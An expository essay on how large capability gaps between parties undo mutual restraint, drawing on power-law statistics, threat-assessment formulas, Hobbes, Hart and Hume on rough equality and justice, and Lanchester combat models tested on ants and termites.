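# How very large differences in capability change the nature of a threat

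## Capability gaps, orders of magnitude and power laws

A capability gap is the ratio between what two parties can do in a stated task or contest. Many arguments about catastrophic risk, whether they concern nuclear weapons, lone attackers or artificial intelligence, rest on the claim that when this ratio is large enough, the things that ordinarily hold a strong party back stop working. A strong man in a crowd can probably beat anyone near him, perhaps two or three people at once, but he cannot fight everybody, he has to sleep, and he buys his food from the people he might want to bully. A person standing over an ant nest faces thousands of opponents and has almost none of these worries. He can destroy the nest in a few minutes, and he may do it by accident while digging.

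### The size of a gap

The size of a capability gap depends on the task. A strong man may lift three times as much as his neighbour but run no faster than she does. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS 2010) also ties capability to a task, defining it as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective. It defines an adversary's capability as the ability to attack with one particular method, so a group that is dangerous with one method can be harmless with another.

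An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred. Adult human heights vary by less than one order of magnitude. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest and shortest adult men in the Guinness records, at 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. It also compares American towns in the 2000 census, when New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000, or more than five orders of magnitude. If fighting strength varies about as little as height, a handful of ordinary people can match the strongest man in the crowd.

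### Three meanings of "power law"

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In discussions of risk the phrase covers three different claims, and people often run them together:

- **Unequal ability:** a few agents (people, firms, states) have most of the ability.
- **Unequal harm:** a few events do most of the damage.
- **Scaling:** an effect grows as a fixed power of some input. Double the radius of a circle and its area quadruples; the area that an explosion damages also follows a power of its energy.

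Unequal ability and unequal harm are claims about distributions, and the same mathematics serves for both. The density, which gives the relative frequency of values close to x, is

p(x) = C x^(-a), for x at or above some minimum x_min,

where a is the exponent and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The minimum has to be there because x^(-a) grows without limit as x approaches zero. Adding up everything from x upwards gives the share of cases that are at least that large:

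P(x) = (x / x_min)^(-(a - 1)).

Take a = 2.4, the exponent that Newman fitted to the number of visits web sites received on one day in 1997. Make x ten times larger and P(x) falls by a factor of 10^1.4, which is about 25. Under this law events at least ten times larger are about 25 times rarer, and the next tenfold step costs another factor of 25, however far out one goes. (The density itself falls by 10^2.4, about 250, because it compares events of almost exactly the two sizes. It is easy to quote one figure where the other belongs.)

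Height is distributed differently. Most men are close to 180 centimetres tall, and nobody reaches 500. If heights followed the law above from a minimum of 180 centimetres, one in 25 men over that minimum would be at least 18 metres tall.

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate totals or averages. Newman calculates that when the exponent a is 2.4, the top fifth of web sites gets about two-thirds of all visits. The largest value in a sample also grows with the number of cases n, roughly as n^(1/(a - 1)), so at a = 2.4 a sample with ten times as many events has a maximum about five times as large. When a is 2 or less, the average never settles, because one new case can be larger than all the earlier ones combined. Newman's fits for solar flares and for wars both fall in that range, so the worst flare or war so far is a poor guide to how large later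 ones could be.

Whether data follow a power law is harder to establish than it looks. A power law makes a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, so for a century researchers looked for a roughly straight line and measured its slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tested this method on 10,000 artificial data points with a known exponent of 2.5. Straight-line fits to the histogram gave values between about 1.2 and 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.5. The paper's own procedure estimates the exponent and the minimum value above which the law holds, checks whether the data could plausibly have come from such a law, and compares it with rivals such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Applied to 24 real data sets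 for which a power law had been proposed, the procedure found some consistent with one and ruled it out for others.

A spread over many orders of magnitude does not prove a power law. Newman's counterexample is the abundance of North American bird species, which covers more than five orders of magnitude and is probably log-normal. Ruling out a power law is only partly reassuring about extreme events, because a log-normal can also have a heavy tail. But it does mean that extending the fitted line is no longer a valid way to estimate the frequency of events larger than any on record.

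### Why none of the three implies the others

Wealth is perhaps the best-measured stand-in for unequal ability. Newman fitted a power-law exponent of 2.09 to the largest American fortunes in 2003, and at 2.1 the richest fifth would hold about 86 per cent of all wealth. Money is an imperfect measure of what a person can do (Newman remarks that Bill Gates could not have sold all his Microsoft shares without depressing their price). We also can't infer from the fortunes alone that rich people cause harm in proportion to their wealth, because harm depends on what they want and on who can stop them.

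Harms can differ greatly in size without similar differences in the capability of the agents who cause them. Earthquakes, for example, vary widely in the harm they do, though no agent causes them. Wildfires on American federal land between 1986 and 1996 spanned six orders of magnitude in area, which probably had more to do with wind and dry ground than with differences among the sparks and matches that started them.

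A scaling law describes how one quantity changes with another, which is different from describing how often each value occurs. Newman makes this distinction in a footnote, using the example of gravity, whose force falls with the square of the distance whether there are many bodies at a given distance or few. An effect can also grow more slowly than its input. In The Conversation, a biologist reports that the trails leaf-cutting ants clear become less effective at moving resources as colonies grow. Scaling produces extreme inequality from a narrow range of inputs only if the exponent is large. If some effect grew as the square of a man's height, the ratio of 4.8 between the tallest and shortest men would become 23, a little over one order of magnitude. The exponent would have to be between 7 and 8 to match the ratio between the largest and smallest populations of American towns.

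The three can compound, however. If an input follows the distribution with a = 2.4 and the effect grows as the square of the input, an effect ten times larger requires an input only about 3.2 times larger. Such an effect is then about five times rarer, instead of the 25 times rarer it would be if the effect were proportional to the input. An argument that relies on this compounding needs separate evidence for the distribution of inputs and for the scaling.

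Power laws concern how often large gaps or large harms occur, not what a large gap does once it exists. The example of the person over the ant nest doesn't depend on a power law, because the gap is a single ratio between two parties. It would be just as large if all people were equally strong and all ants equally weak.

### Ability, intent and exposure

A threat requires the ability to do harm, the intent to do it, and someone exposed to it, so a capability gap alone is not a threat. Defence analysts use a shorter formula, "threat = capability × intent", which Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament. Singer described perceived threat as the product of estimated capability and estimated intent, so reducing either to zero removes the threat. He proposed reducing capability by handing the weapons to the United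 Nations, but Greenhough observes that the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent instead.

Exposure appears as vulnerability in a related formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains vulnerability as the probability that protection fails under the load the threat puts on it. In a DHS example, guards fail to stop an attack one time in ten and security equipment fails three times in ten, so 3 per cent of attempted attacks succeed. Those rates can only hold for attackers about as strong as the planners assumed. Against a far stronger attacker, both rates approach one, and so does their product. A widening capability gap therefore increases exposure as well as ability.

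Intent is the awkward term. DHS distinguishes a threat, which somebody or something directs at a target, from a hazard, which is not directed at one. By that distinction, the man digging over the nest is a hazard. He is indifferent to the ants, meaning that he has no concern for them and harms them as a side effect of digging. If intent means the wish to harm, the product is zero even though the ants die. Intent covers him only if it includes whatever the strong party is trying to achieve. DHS's general definition of intent, a desire to achieve an objective, is broad enough to include his desire for a flower bed.

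### How a difference of degree becomes one of kind

The simplest explanation for why ordinary restraints would stop working at some point, rather than only weaken, is a threshold, where a change in amount produces a different kind of outcome. Water behind a levee can rise from two metres below the top to one metre below it and leave the streets dry, but another metre and a half floods them. The National Academies use the levees of New Orleans as their example of vulnerability, and their account of Hurricane Katrina also shows that a threshold may not be where people think it is. In some areas the surge rose above the level the engineers had designed for, but in others the defences collapsed at lower water levels because the soil under them was weaker than anyone had expected.

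The classic statement of the general idea comes from physics, in Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which argued that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to work out how large systems behave. One of its examples compares four molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, with twice the mass, does so a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory predicts that it would in time. For sugar, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to think of the molecule as inverting. The same laws govern all four, yet a chemist has to describe sugar as having a fixed left- or right-handed form, which would be wrong for ammonia.

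It is doubtful how much of Anderson's argument applies to contests between agents. His "more" means more components in one system, while a capability gap concerns how much one party can do compared with another. His transitions become perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. He also wrote that there may be no useful parallel between the simple physical cases and cultural ones, though he closed with two examples from economics: Marx on quantity turning into quality, and an exchange in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different and Hemingway replies that they have more money. The physical cases prove that unchanged laws can produce new behaviour at a new scale, but they don't settle whether a very strong party differs from a strong one in more than degree. That requires evidence about the particular contest. The evidence need not show a sharp threshold, since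 a restraint that disappears gradually as the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold is still absent at a hundredfold.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument about very large gaps runs as follows.

1. Near equals can check one another. Under rough equality, the condition in which no individual can dominate the others for long without help, people can combine against a strong neighbour, threaten him with a cost (deterrence) or withhold what he needs from them.
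2. Beyond some gap these checks fail.
3. Past that gap the strong party can harm many others without suffering harm in return and without needing them.
4. The safety of the weak then rests on the strong party's aims, or on prevention beforehand.
5. Some gaps that already exist, or that people can foresee, are that large.

The fourth premise follows from the parts of a threat, which are ability, intent and exposure. If ability is great and exposure nearly complete, only intent can still make a difference, unless somebody acts earlier to keep the ability from arising or to put the weak out of reach. Harm may not occur, since the man over the nest may be fond of ants. But the ants cannot rely on his fondness, because they could not punish him if he changed his mind.

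The second premise does not specify how large the gap must be, and the checks it covers may fail at different gaps. A man could become too strong for any crowd to defeat and still need its bakers for food. This is dependence: the strong party needs something it can get only if the weak party survives or cooperates. Dependence can remain a check after numbers and retaliation have failed, so a critic can accept that the weak would lose every possible fight and still reject the third premise. The argument also fits poorly with an attacker who kills thousands and dies in the act. He suffers harm in return, but deterrence fails because he accepts that harm.

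The fifth premise is an empirical claim, and the first four could all be true even if no such gap existed. The rule about naming the task matters most here. A pocket calculator beats every human at long division by several orders of magnitude, but this endangers nobody. The relevant gaps are in tasks that would let one party harm others, protect itself from them and manage without them, and a lead in one of those tasks does not establish a lead in the rest.

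## Rough equality of strength as the basis of mutual restraint

The argument's first premise is that near equals can check one another. Its classic defence comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*. He knew that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he thought the differences too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim too. He wrote that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by "secret machination" or by "confederacy" with others who face the same danger.

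Alliance and secret killing put different limits on a strong man. An alliance combines the strength of its members, so a strong enough man could defeat it (how strong is a question for combat mathematics). A secret killing takes hardly any strength, only a victim who is physically vulnerable and sometimes off his guard. A man ten times as strong as his neighbours might defeat any group they could raise and still have good reason to fear being poisoned.

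Hobbes thought minds even more equal than bodies. He argued that most practical wisdom is experience, which people gain equally in equal time. He also said that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, and took this as the usual sign of a fair distribution. He made an exception for science, which very few people have, and only in a few things. He mentioned this exception only in passing, but it matters more when considering very large capability gaps, because modern weapons and machines come from that kind of knowledge.

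Hobbes thought that rough equality leads to conflict. Two people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, and when both want the same thing they become enemies, each with a reason to strike first. The result is a war of every man against every man. Because people can all hurt one another, they have a reason to accept restraint, but Hobbes thought they could secure it only by setting up a common power to punish whoever breaks the rules.

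*Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of the same book, covers the opposite case, in which one party is far stronger than the rest. People set up a sovereign because none of them could rule the others by force. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to join them, since he could have ruled and defended everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes's actual example is God, and he derived God's right to afflict people, even innocent ones like Job, from omnipotence alone.

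### Why even the strongest person needs the rules

Three centuries later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), restated the point without the theology. He asked what rules any society must have if its members simply want to go on living, and derived them from five facts he called truisms. People are vulnerable to attack and approximately equal, and they have limited altruism, limited resources, and limited understanding and strength of will. Hart remarked more than once that these facts might have been otherwise.

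By "approximate equality," Hart means only that no one can dominate others for long without help. He accepts that people differ greatly in strength and, unlike Hobbes, thinks they differ even more in intellect. A bully can still rule a street for an afternoon, and a dictator with help can rule a country for decades. But even the strongest person must sleep at times, and he loses his superiority while he sleeps. He can post guards, but then he has to keep them content. For people in this position, a system of mutual forbearance is irksome at times but still better than unrestrained aggression.

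Hart then imagined some men immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, either because they were far above the present average or because most men were far below it. Such men might gain a great deal by attacking others and very little by holding back. He called this the fantasy of giants among pygmies.

Hart lists vulnerability separately from equality of strength. Some animals have shells or external skeletons that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and if humans became like them, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. Hart imagined this change affecting everybody. If it affected only one party, the parties would become unequal even though that party's power to attack had not increased. A man of ordinary strength in perfect armour may have very little reason to bargain with his neighbours, while even a giant has some if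 a knife can kill him.

Approximate equality also explains why punishment works. Some people will always try to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them, and obeying would be foolish if nobody stopped them. Hart argued that sanctions can succeed because the people who would cooperate voluntarily are normally stronger together than any likely combination of offenders, so the individual victim does not have to be strong. But if some people were vastly more powerful than others, the offenders might be the stronger side. Trying to punish them would then fail, and would be at least as dangerous as the offences.

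In that situation, Hart thought, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Because resources are scarce, there would be several strong men, each with a following. They would fight now and then, and at other times the risk of defeat would keep an uneasy peace between them. They might accept rules on matters not worth a fight. In his picture, then, mutual restraint exists only among the strong men, who are nearly equal in strength, while their followers get whatever protection the strong men choose to give.

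Hart used states as a real example, since they have differed enormously in strength. For centuries, he wrote, these disparities made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open how far atomic weapons, once available to all, would even out the balance of power and allow something closer to domestic criminal law.

The example supports him less than he suggested. Hobbes had used it too, but he blamed the independence of states. Kings stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another because there is no common power above them. On that account, even perfectly equal states would lack sanctions. Since states have been both independent and unequal, we cannot tell from their history alone which condition is responsible. States also do not sleep, so one of the checks on a strong man does not apply to them.

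Another limit is that rough equality produces restraint only among people who care what happens to them, as most people do most of the time. In discussing limited altruism, Hart observed that people are neither angels, who would never need rules against harming others, nor devils, who would destroy regardless of the harm to themselves. Among devils, mutual restraint would be impossible however equal they were.

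### Creatures too weak to resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asked what would become of justice if there were no equality at all. He had already imagined changes to other conditions. Rules of property would be pointless if everyone had everything they wanted, or if everyone cared for others as much as for themselves. In a shipwreck or a starving city, the rules give way to self-preservation. Hume concluded from such cases that justice owes its existence and its merit to its usefulness, and that it is useful only in the ordinary circumstances between these extremes.

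Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, however much we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no property that we had to respect. Our dealings with them would not be society, which he thought requires some degree of equality. They would keep their possessions by our permission, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

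Hume made the creatures rational, so they could understand and keep an agreement. They are excluded because they have nothing to bargain with. He also made their weakness absolute. A people who lose every battle but can still burn down a storehouse do not fit his description, because their conquerors feel the effects of their resentment. The thought experiment therefore covers only the extreme case, and we cannot tell from it whether a hundredfold or thousandfold gap is close enough to count. Two paragraphs later he imagined people who were each entirely self-sufficient, and again found no place for justice. He evidently thought that justice depends separately on the power to resist and on mutual need.

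Hume added equality of power to his theory late. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, pointed out that his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. As a counterexample to the new condition, she noted that children can have rights under laws they take no part in making. She charitably read Hume as saying that the powerless cannot depend on the conventions of the powerful to cover them.

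Hume's conclusion contains a descriptive claim and a moral one. The descriptive claim is that when the weak cannot resist, the strong lose their self-interested reason for restraint, because using their power never causes them any inconvenience. The moral claim is that the obligation of justice also ends. The first can be true while the second is false. A slaveholder whom nobody can punish has no prudential reason to free his slaves, but most people today would say that he does them an injustice every day he keeps them. Hobbes had treated the two claims as one when he derived God's right to afflict people from God's power to do so. On Baier's reading, Hume asserts little more than the descriptive claim. The argument about very large gaps in capability depends only on that claim, since it concerns how safe the weak are.

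### Whether justice depends on the power to retaliate

Critics have mostly attacked the moral claim. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, lectures that became the basis of her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objected to theories that derive justice from an agreement between parties of roughly equal power and resources. John Rawls's theory is the best-known modern example. According to Maria Isabel Limongi's summary of the objection in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume* (2025), such theories, from Hobbes to Rawls, leave out animals, people with disabilities and nations without resources, and Hume has the same problem although he did not believe in a social contract. Those left out often have the most to fear from mistreatment. Nussbaum's alternative starts from the observation that love and compassion, as well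 as advantage, tie human beings together. If so, justice need not depend on mutual advantage.

*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Ivana Zagorac, 2015) reports a case from the British political philosopher Brian Barry in which humans meet a species with far more advanced technology. On Hume's account, justice between the two species would lapse at once, and Barry held that it would lapse even among humans themselves. That last claim is doubtful, because the newcomers' arrival would not by itself make humans any less able to resist one another. The rest of the example is still awkward for Hume's account, because few people would agree that the newcomers did them no injustice by taking their homes, and it is hard to see why the answer should change when the homes belong to somebody weaker.

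A Humean can answer that cruelty to the powerless is still wrong under the laws of humanity, even if "injustice" is the wrong name for it. The choice of name may matter less than it seems, because in this part of the *Enquiry* justice mainly means the rules of property. Limongi stresses that Hume can exclude animals from those rules without denying them protection from suffering. Drawing on the philosophers Arthur Kuflik and Simon Hope, she also argues that he did not rest justice on self-interest alone. People first make such rules for their own advantage but come to value them for the sake of society, and they may then extend them to others who could not have forced them to. Hume did write that the boundaries of justice widen as families join into societies and societies begin to deal with one another.

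Zagorac examined how much protection humanity would give. She found that people can sympathize with any creature that feels, but seldom act on that sympathy outside a small circle of family and friends. Acting on it is admirable but largely optional, and with a few exceptions, such as a parent's duty to a child, it gives the weak no claim on the strong. Nor does it require the strong to give up interests that conflict with those of the weak. The strong can also be kind in ways that the weak do not want. She cites Michael Ridge's example of travellers on a spaceship who come across a less advanced people whose planet faces ecological disaster. These people could live just as well on another planet but refuse to go, so the travellers, sure that they are doing good, move them by force. Zagorac concluded that humanity is better than no protection, but not sufficient.

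The critics and the Humean are closer on the facts than their dispute over the word "justice" suggests, because neither has shown that a duty enforces itself. The strong may be restrained very effectively by a belief that they owe the weak justice, or by the compassion that Nussbaum describes. But both work through what the strong want, and the weak have no means of their own to enforce either. The safety of the weak therefore still depends on what the strong want, as in the fourth premise of the argument.

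The weak may, however, have help from others, as children do. A baby cannot retaliate against anyone, yet it is usually much safer than Hume's creatures would be, because adults are near equals of one another and those who care about children can punish an adult who hurts one. Hart's account of sanctions requires only this equality among the possible protectors, not equality between attacker and victim. A large gap between two parties is therefore less dangerous when others as strong as the stronger one are willing to step in. This protection fails if there is only one strong party, or if all the strong agree to leave the weak outside the rules.

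### Inequality that comes from organisation

Hume described agreement among the strong in his own three examples, which were animals, the native peoples of the Americas under European rule, and women. He wrote only of animals that their situation was plainly that of his imaginary creatures.

Hume wrote that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to colonised peoples as to animals, and led them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. Limongi stresses the word "imagine" and reads Hume as reporting a European opinion, leaving it open to correction, and criticising the conduct that followed, though she admits that he asserts the superiority itself in his own voice. The example counts against Hume's view that the laws of humanity would protect those whom justice did not reach,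 because those laws had failed in the first human case he mentioned.

The example also suggests that the strong act on the gap in strength they believe exists, which may be larger than the real one. Limongi explains that by civilisation Hume meant such things as law and refined manners. These belong to a society and do not make any one of its members much stronger. A colonist had to sleep like anyone else, and a weaker person could kill him in secret, as Hobbes said of people in general. Any advantage he had over the people around him came largely from his society and what it had equipped him with.

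Hume's discussion of women makes the role of organisation explicit. He wrote that in many nations men reduce women to something like slavery and deny them all property. Men in every country have enough bodily force to maintain this tyranny, but only "when united". The ordinary difference in strength between a man and a woman is far too small to make her incapable of all resistance. That takes a confederacy of men in which each can count on the others not to side with his wife. Hume thought women are commonly able to break the confederacy by their "insinuation, address, and charms", and so to share the rights and privileges of society.

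Limongi reads this as something that women win for themselves. They already live among men as wives and companions, so they can make their resentment felt long before they have any legal standing. She also retells a story from one of Hume's essays, in which the women of Scythia secretly conspired against their husbands and, acting together on the same night, caught them all drunk, chained them and blinded them. Hume called this barbarous, but he laid much of the blame on men for abusing their authority, because he thought tyrants produce rebels.

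He was too optimistic about charm, which does not restrain a husband who is unmoved by it. Limongi concedes that the women in his account remain subordinate and confined to private life. His example is better evidence of how men created the inequality than of how women could end it.

Scholars disagree about whether any human group fits the thought experiment. Baier was sure that Hume had women in mind and that thinking about them led him to add the condition of equality. Limongi gives equal weight to the three examples of animals, colonised peoples and women. He argues that none fits completely, because all three can make their masters feel their resentment to some degree, animals least and women most. According to Zagorac, Hope takes the word "species" to mean that no such imbalance could exist between human beings. If Limongi or Hope is right, colonised peoples and women were never creatures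 of this kind, though others treated them as if they were.

Hart argued that a legal system needs enough people who accept its rules voluntarily, but that once these people have built up coercive power, they can use it against others besides offenders. They can keep a subject group, smaller or larger than their own, in permanent inferiority. Whether they succeed depends on their means of coercion, their solidarity and their discipline, and on how far their subjects are helpless or unable to organise. His examples of societies that denied whole classes of people basic protection include slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. The masters in these societies did not need to be far stronger individually than their subjects, because an organised group can keep watch while some of its members sleep.

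Hobbes wrote that the members of a multitude, however large, can expect no defence from their numbers if each follows his own judgement, and that a very few people who agree with one another can easily subdue them. He added that no fixed number is enough for safety, because the number needed depends on comparison with the enemy.

The first premise is therefore well supported for individuals who act alone, but much less so for groups. People of nearly equal strength can form parties of extremely unequal strength, so comparing individuals can miss the gap that matters. Where organisation creates the gap, the weak can reduce it by organising too. This is one reason Hart thought that a system run only for a dominant group may grow more repressive and less stable, under a latent threat of upheaval. Hume's creatures could not pose such a threat, because greater numbers do not help if each creature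 is incapable of any resistance.

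## How far numbers can offset individual strength

Unlike Hume's creatures, most weak parties can do some harm, and a large enough crowd of them may still restrain a strong opponent. The argument's second premise is that numbers stop being enough beyond some gap in capability, and mathematical models of combat give a rough estimate of that gap. The usual starting point is a pair of models that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He treated a battle as attrition, in which both sides lose members until one has none left.

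### The square law and the linear law

Suppose that S strong fighters meet W weak ones. Each strong fighter kills weak ones at a rate α, and each weak fighter kills strong ones at a rate β, so the capability gap in this contest is α/β. In Lanchester's first model everyone can find and reach an enemy, and several fighters can attack the same opponent at once. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are attacking it:

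dS/dt = -βW and dW/dt = -αS.

Multiply the first equation by αS and the second by βW, and both right-hand sides become -αβSW. This means that αS² and βW² fall at the same speed, so the difference αS² - βW² keeps its starting value throughout the battle. If that value is positive, the strong side cannot be the one that runs out of fighters, because the difference would then be zero or less. The strong side therefore wins when

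α/β > (W/S)²,

where S and W are the numbers at the start. This is the square law. To beat three times as many opponents, fighters must be more than nine times as effective.

The lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* illustrate the square law with 200 machine guns that exactly match 1,000 rifles. Each machine gun has 25 times the firepower of a rifle, so the guns start with five times the total firepower. But five rifles can aim at each gun, so a gun lasts a fifth as long as a rifle and does only five times as much damage before it is destroyed.

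Lanchester's second model is for fights in which concentrating an attack brings no benefit. Two forces may be firing into an area where they believe the enemy to be, without seeing any particular target. The more people there are in the area, the more often a shot hits somebody, so a side's losses also grow with its own numbers:

dS/dt = -βSW and dW/dt = -αSW.

Dividing one equation by the other removes the numbers. The weak side loses α/β fighters for every strong one, however many are on the field, and αS - βW stays constant. The strong side wins when

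α/β > W/S,

which is the linear law. In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge derived the same condition from a series of one-to-one duels. Both sides' losses are then proportional to the number of pairs fighting, which again cancels, and the spare members of the larger side have to wait their turn.

### One against a thousand

A single fighter facing 1,000 weaker ones must be 1,000,000 times as strong as each of them to match them under the square law, but only 1,000 times as strong under the linear law. The square law requires a larger advantage only because it assumes the 1,000 can attack together.

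Even in the open, a larger force has to arrive together to get the full benefit of its numbers. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) considers 100 soldiers who fight two groups of 50, equally skilled, one after the other. Under the square law, the undivided force beats both groups and still has 71 soldiers left. By the same arithmetic, a lone fighter whose 1,000 opponents come one at a time needs only a 1,000-fold advantage over each of them, and if they come in groups of ten he needs a 10,000-fold advantage. This is a fairly exact counterpart to Hobbes's warning about uncoordinated multitudes.

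Lanchester had guns in mind, and a gun does nothing to stop an incoming bullet. A strong wrestler is also hard to hurt. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, allowed for this by adding two parameters, θ (theta) for the weight of numbers and λ (lambda) for the weight of individual ability. The strong side then wins when

α/β > (W/S)^(θ/λ).

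The square law has θ = 2 and λ = 1, while in the linear law both equal 1. When λ is 2, a fighter's ability lowers his own side's death rate as much as it raises the enemy's. Setting θ = 1 and λ = 2 gives

dS/dt = -(β/α)SW and dW/dt = -(α/β)SW,

so that α²S - β²W stays constant. The strong side needs only the square root of the ratio of numbers, which for one against 1,000 is about 32.

Their other change allows for crowding. A thousand people cannot all reach one man, and the tenth attacker adds less than the second did. The lecture notes *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals* set out this version in full. Each strong fighter's death rate is β times g(W/S), and each weak fighter's is α times g(S/W), where g(r) = Kr/(A + r). However many attackers there are per opponent, g never exceeds K, and it reaches half of K when there are A of them. The sides are evenly matched when both lose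 the same fraction of their members in the same time. Writing r for W/S, the strong side wins when

α/β > r(1 + Ar)/(A + r).

With A = 3 and r = 1,000, this is 2,992. When r is very large, the right-hand side is close to A times r, so the requirement is proportional to numbers, as in the linear law, but three times as high.

| Kind of fight | α/β must exceed | 100 against 1,000 | 1 against 1,000 |
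|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | (W/S)² | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Crowding limits attackers (λ = 1, A = 3) | r(1 + Ar)/(A + r) | about 24 | about 3,000 |
| Linear law | W/S | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strength also protects (θ = 1, λ = 2) | √(W/S) | about 3.2 | about 32 |

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons chose these values of λ, θ and A as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a mob attacking a strong man. In such a fight, strength probably protects the man, and his attackers probably get in one another's way. Putting λ = 2 into the crowding model gives about 55, still far more than any human's advantage in bare-handed fighting, so the mathematics supports Hart's rough equality on this point. It also fits the common idea that a strong man can handle two or three people. Three opponents require a ninefold advantage under the square law, a threefold one in duels, and one of about 1.7 if strength also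 protects him.

### Where the models strain

Lanchester's equations treat the number of fighters as a continuous quantity. This causes little error in an army of 5,000, but it means a lone fighter can be reduced to half a fighter who kills at half the rate. A real lone fighter keeps fighting until he is killed, and when that happens depends partly on luck.

If every weak fighter still standing has the same small chance of killing him at each moment, a man with exactly the millionfold advantage of the square law outlives all 1,000 opponents about 61 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, a man with a thousandfold advantage in duels wins all 1,000 of them about 37 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of surviving, he would need an advantage of about 50 million in the open, or about 100,000 in duels. The thresholds in the table therefore mark roughly where his chances become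 reasonable, and he would need a considerably larger advantage to live for a long time among people who wish him dead.

The models also assume that everyone fights to the death, which members of the weaker side may be unwilling to do. Suppose the lone fighter is 500,000 times as effective as each of the thousand. Under the square law the crowd wins, but 293 of its members die first. Johnson and MacKay calculate the risk for a soldier whose side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by three to one and fights until the enemy is gone. His chance of dying is one in three under the linear law and about one in 18 under the square law. A crowd that can surround its enemy therefore finds volunteers more easily than one that must go through a doorway. Against a very strong opponent, even the lower risk may be too high, and numbers can fail as a check because people stay at home.

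Concealment changes the calculation again. In S. J. Deitchman's 1962 model of ambush, the hidden side aims at visible targets while the other side can only fire into an area. The hidden side wins if its individual advantage, α/β, is greater than W²/(2S), where S is the number of hidden fighters and W is the number of opponents. In an example from the lecture notes on human combat, ten ambushers face 100 opponents, and being hidden gives each ambusher a thousandfold advantage over each opponent. They need an advantage of more than 500, so they win, with half of them still alive. A weak party can also hide, and concealment then works against the strong one.

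All these results assume that the weak can do at least a little damage. If β is zero, as when arrows cannot pierce a steel hull, dS/dt is zero and the strong side never loses anyone. The square-law condition αS² > βW² and the linear condition then hold however large W is. This is the mathematical form of Hume's thought experiment, and of Hart's armoured animals if only one party had the armour.

Numbers then no longer affect who wins, but they still affect how long winning takes. If the strong can always find a target, killing W opponents takes time proportional to W. If targets become harder to find as they become fewer, each tenfold reduction takes as long as the one before, and the last few may survive for a very long time. Humans have not eradicated ants, although no number of ants could defeat a human army. Numbers can still matter when β is very small but not zero. If each attacker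 has a one in a million chance of hurting an opponent, he is safe from ten people but in some danger from ten million, provided they can all reach him.

### Battles between ants

Ants suit these models because their colonies fight battles with many deaths, and worker size varies between species. Franks and Partridge suggested that army ants, which attack in great numbers, rely on the square law. They thought that some slave-making ants do the opposite. Defenders outnumber these raiders, which release chemicals that break up the defence into duels.

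Terrence McGlynn's *Do Lanchester's laws of combat describe competition in ants?* (2000) found that when ant species competed for food, larger ants tended to win one-to-one contests, while species with small workers did better in the open than in confined spaces. Both results agree with Lanchester's models, but neither is a strong test of them. *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish* (Černý, Lee and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the square law and the linear law make the same prediction when there is one animal on each side, so duels cannot be used to tell the laws apart. On the second result, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons added that large and small ants may differ in how well they find food in narrow places.

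Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams tested the square law more directly in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005) by counting deaths when groups of red imported fire ants fought in different numerical ratios. The casualties did not fit the square law. A group's fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to its size, as in the linear law, even though the ants were free to gang up.

Termites gave an intermediate result. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) staged 27 battles in small dishes between workers from paired colonies, with 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Video recordings suggested that each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were near, perhaps because one could hold an opponent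 while another attacked it. This differs from Lanchester's mechanism, in which the larger side's numerical advantage grows as the battle goes on, even if nearby allies don't make each fighter more effective.

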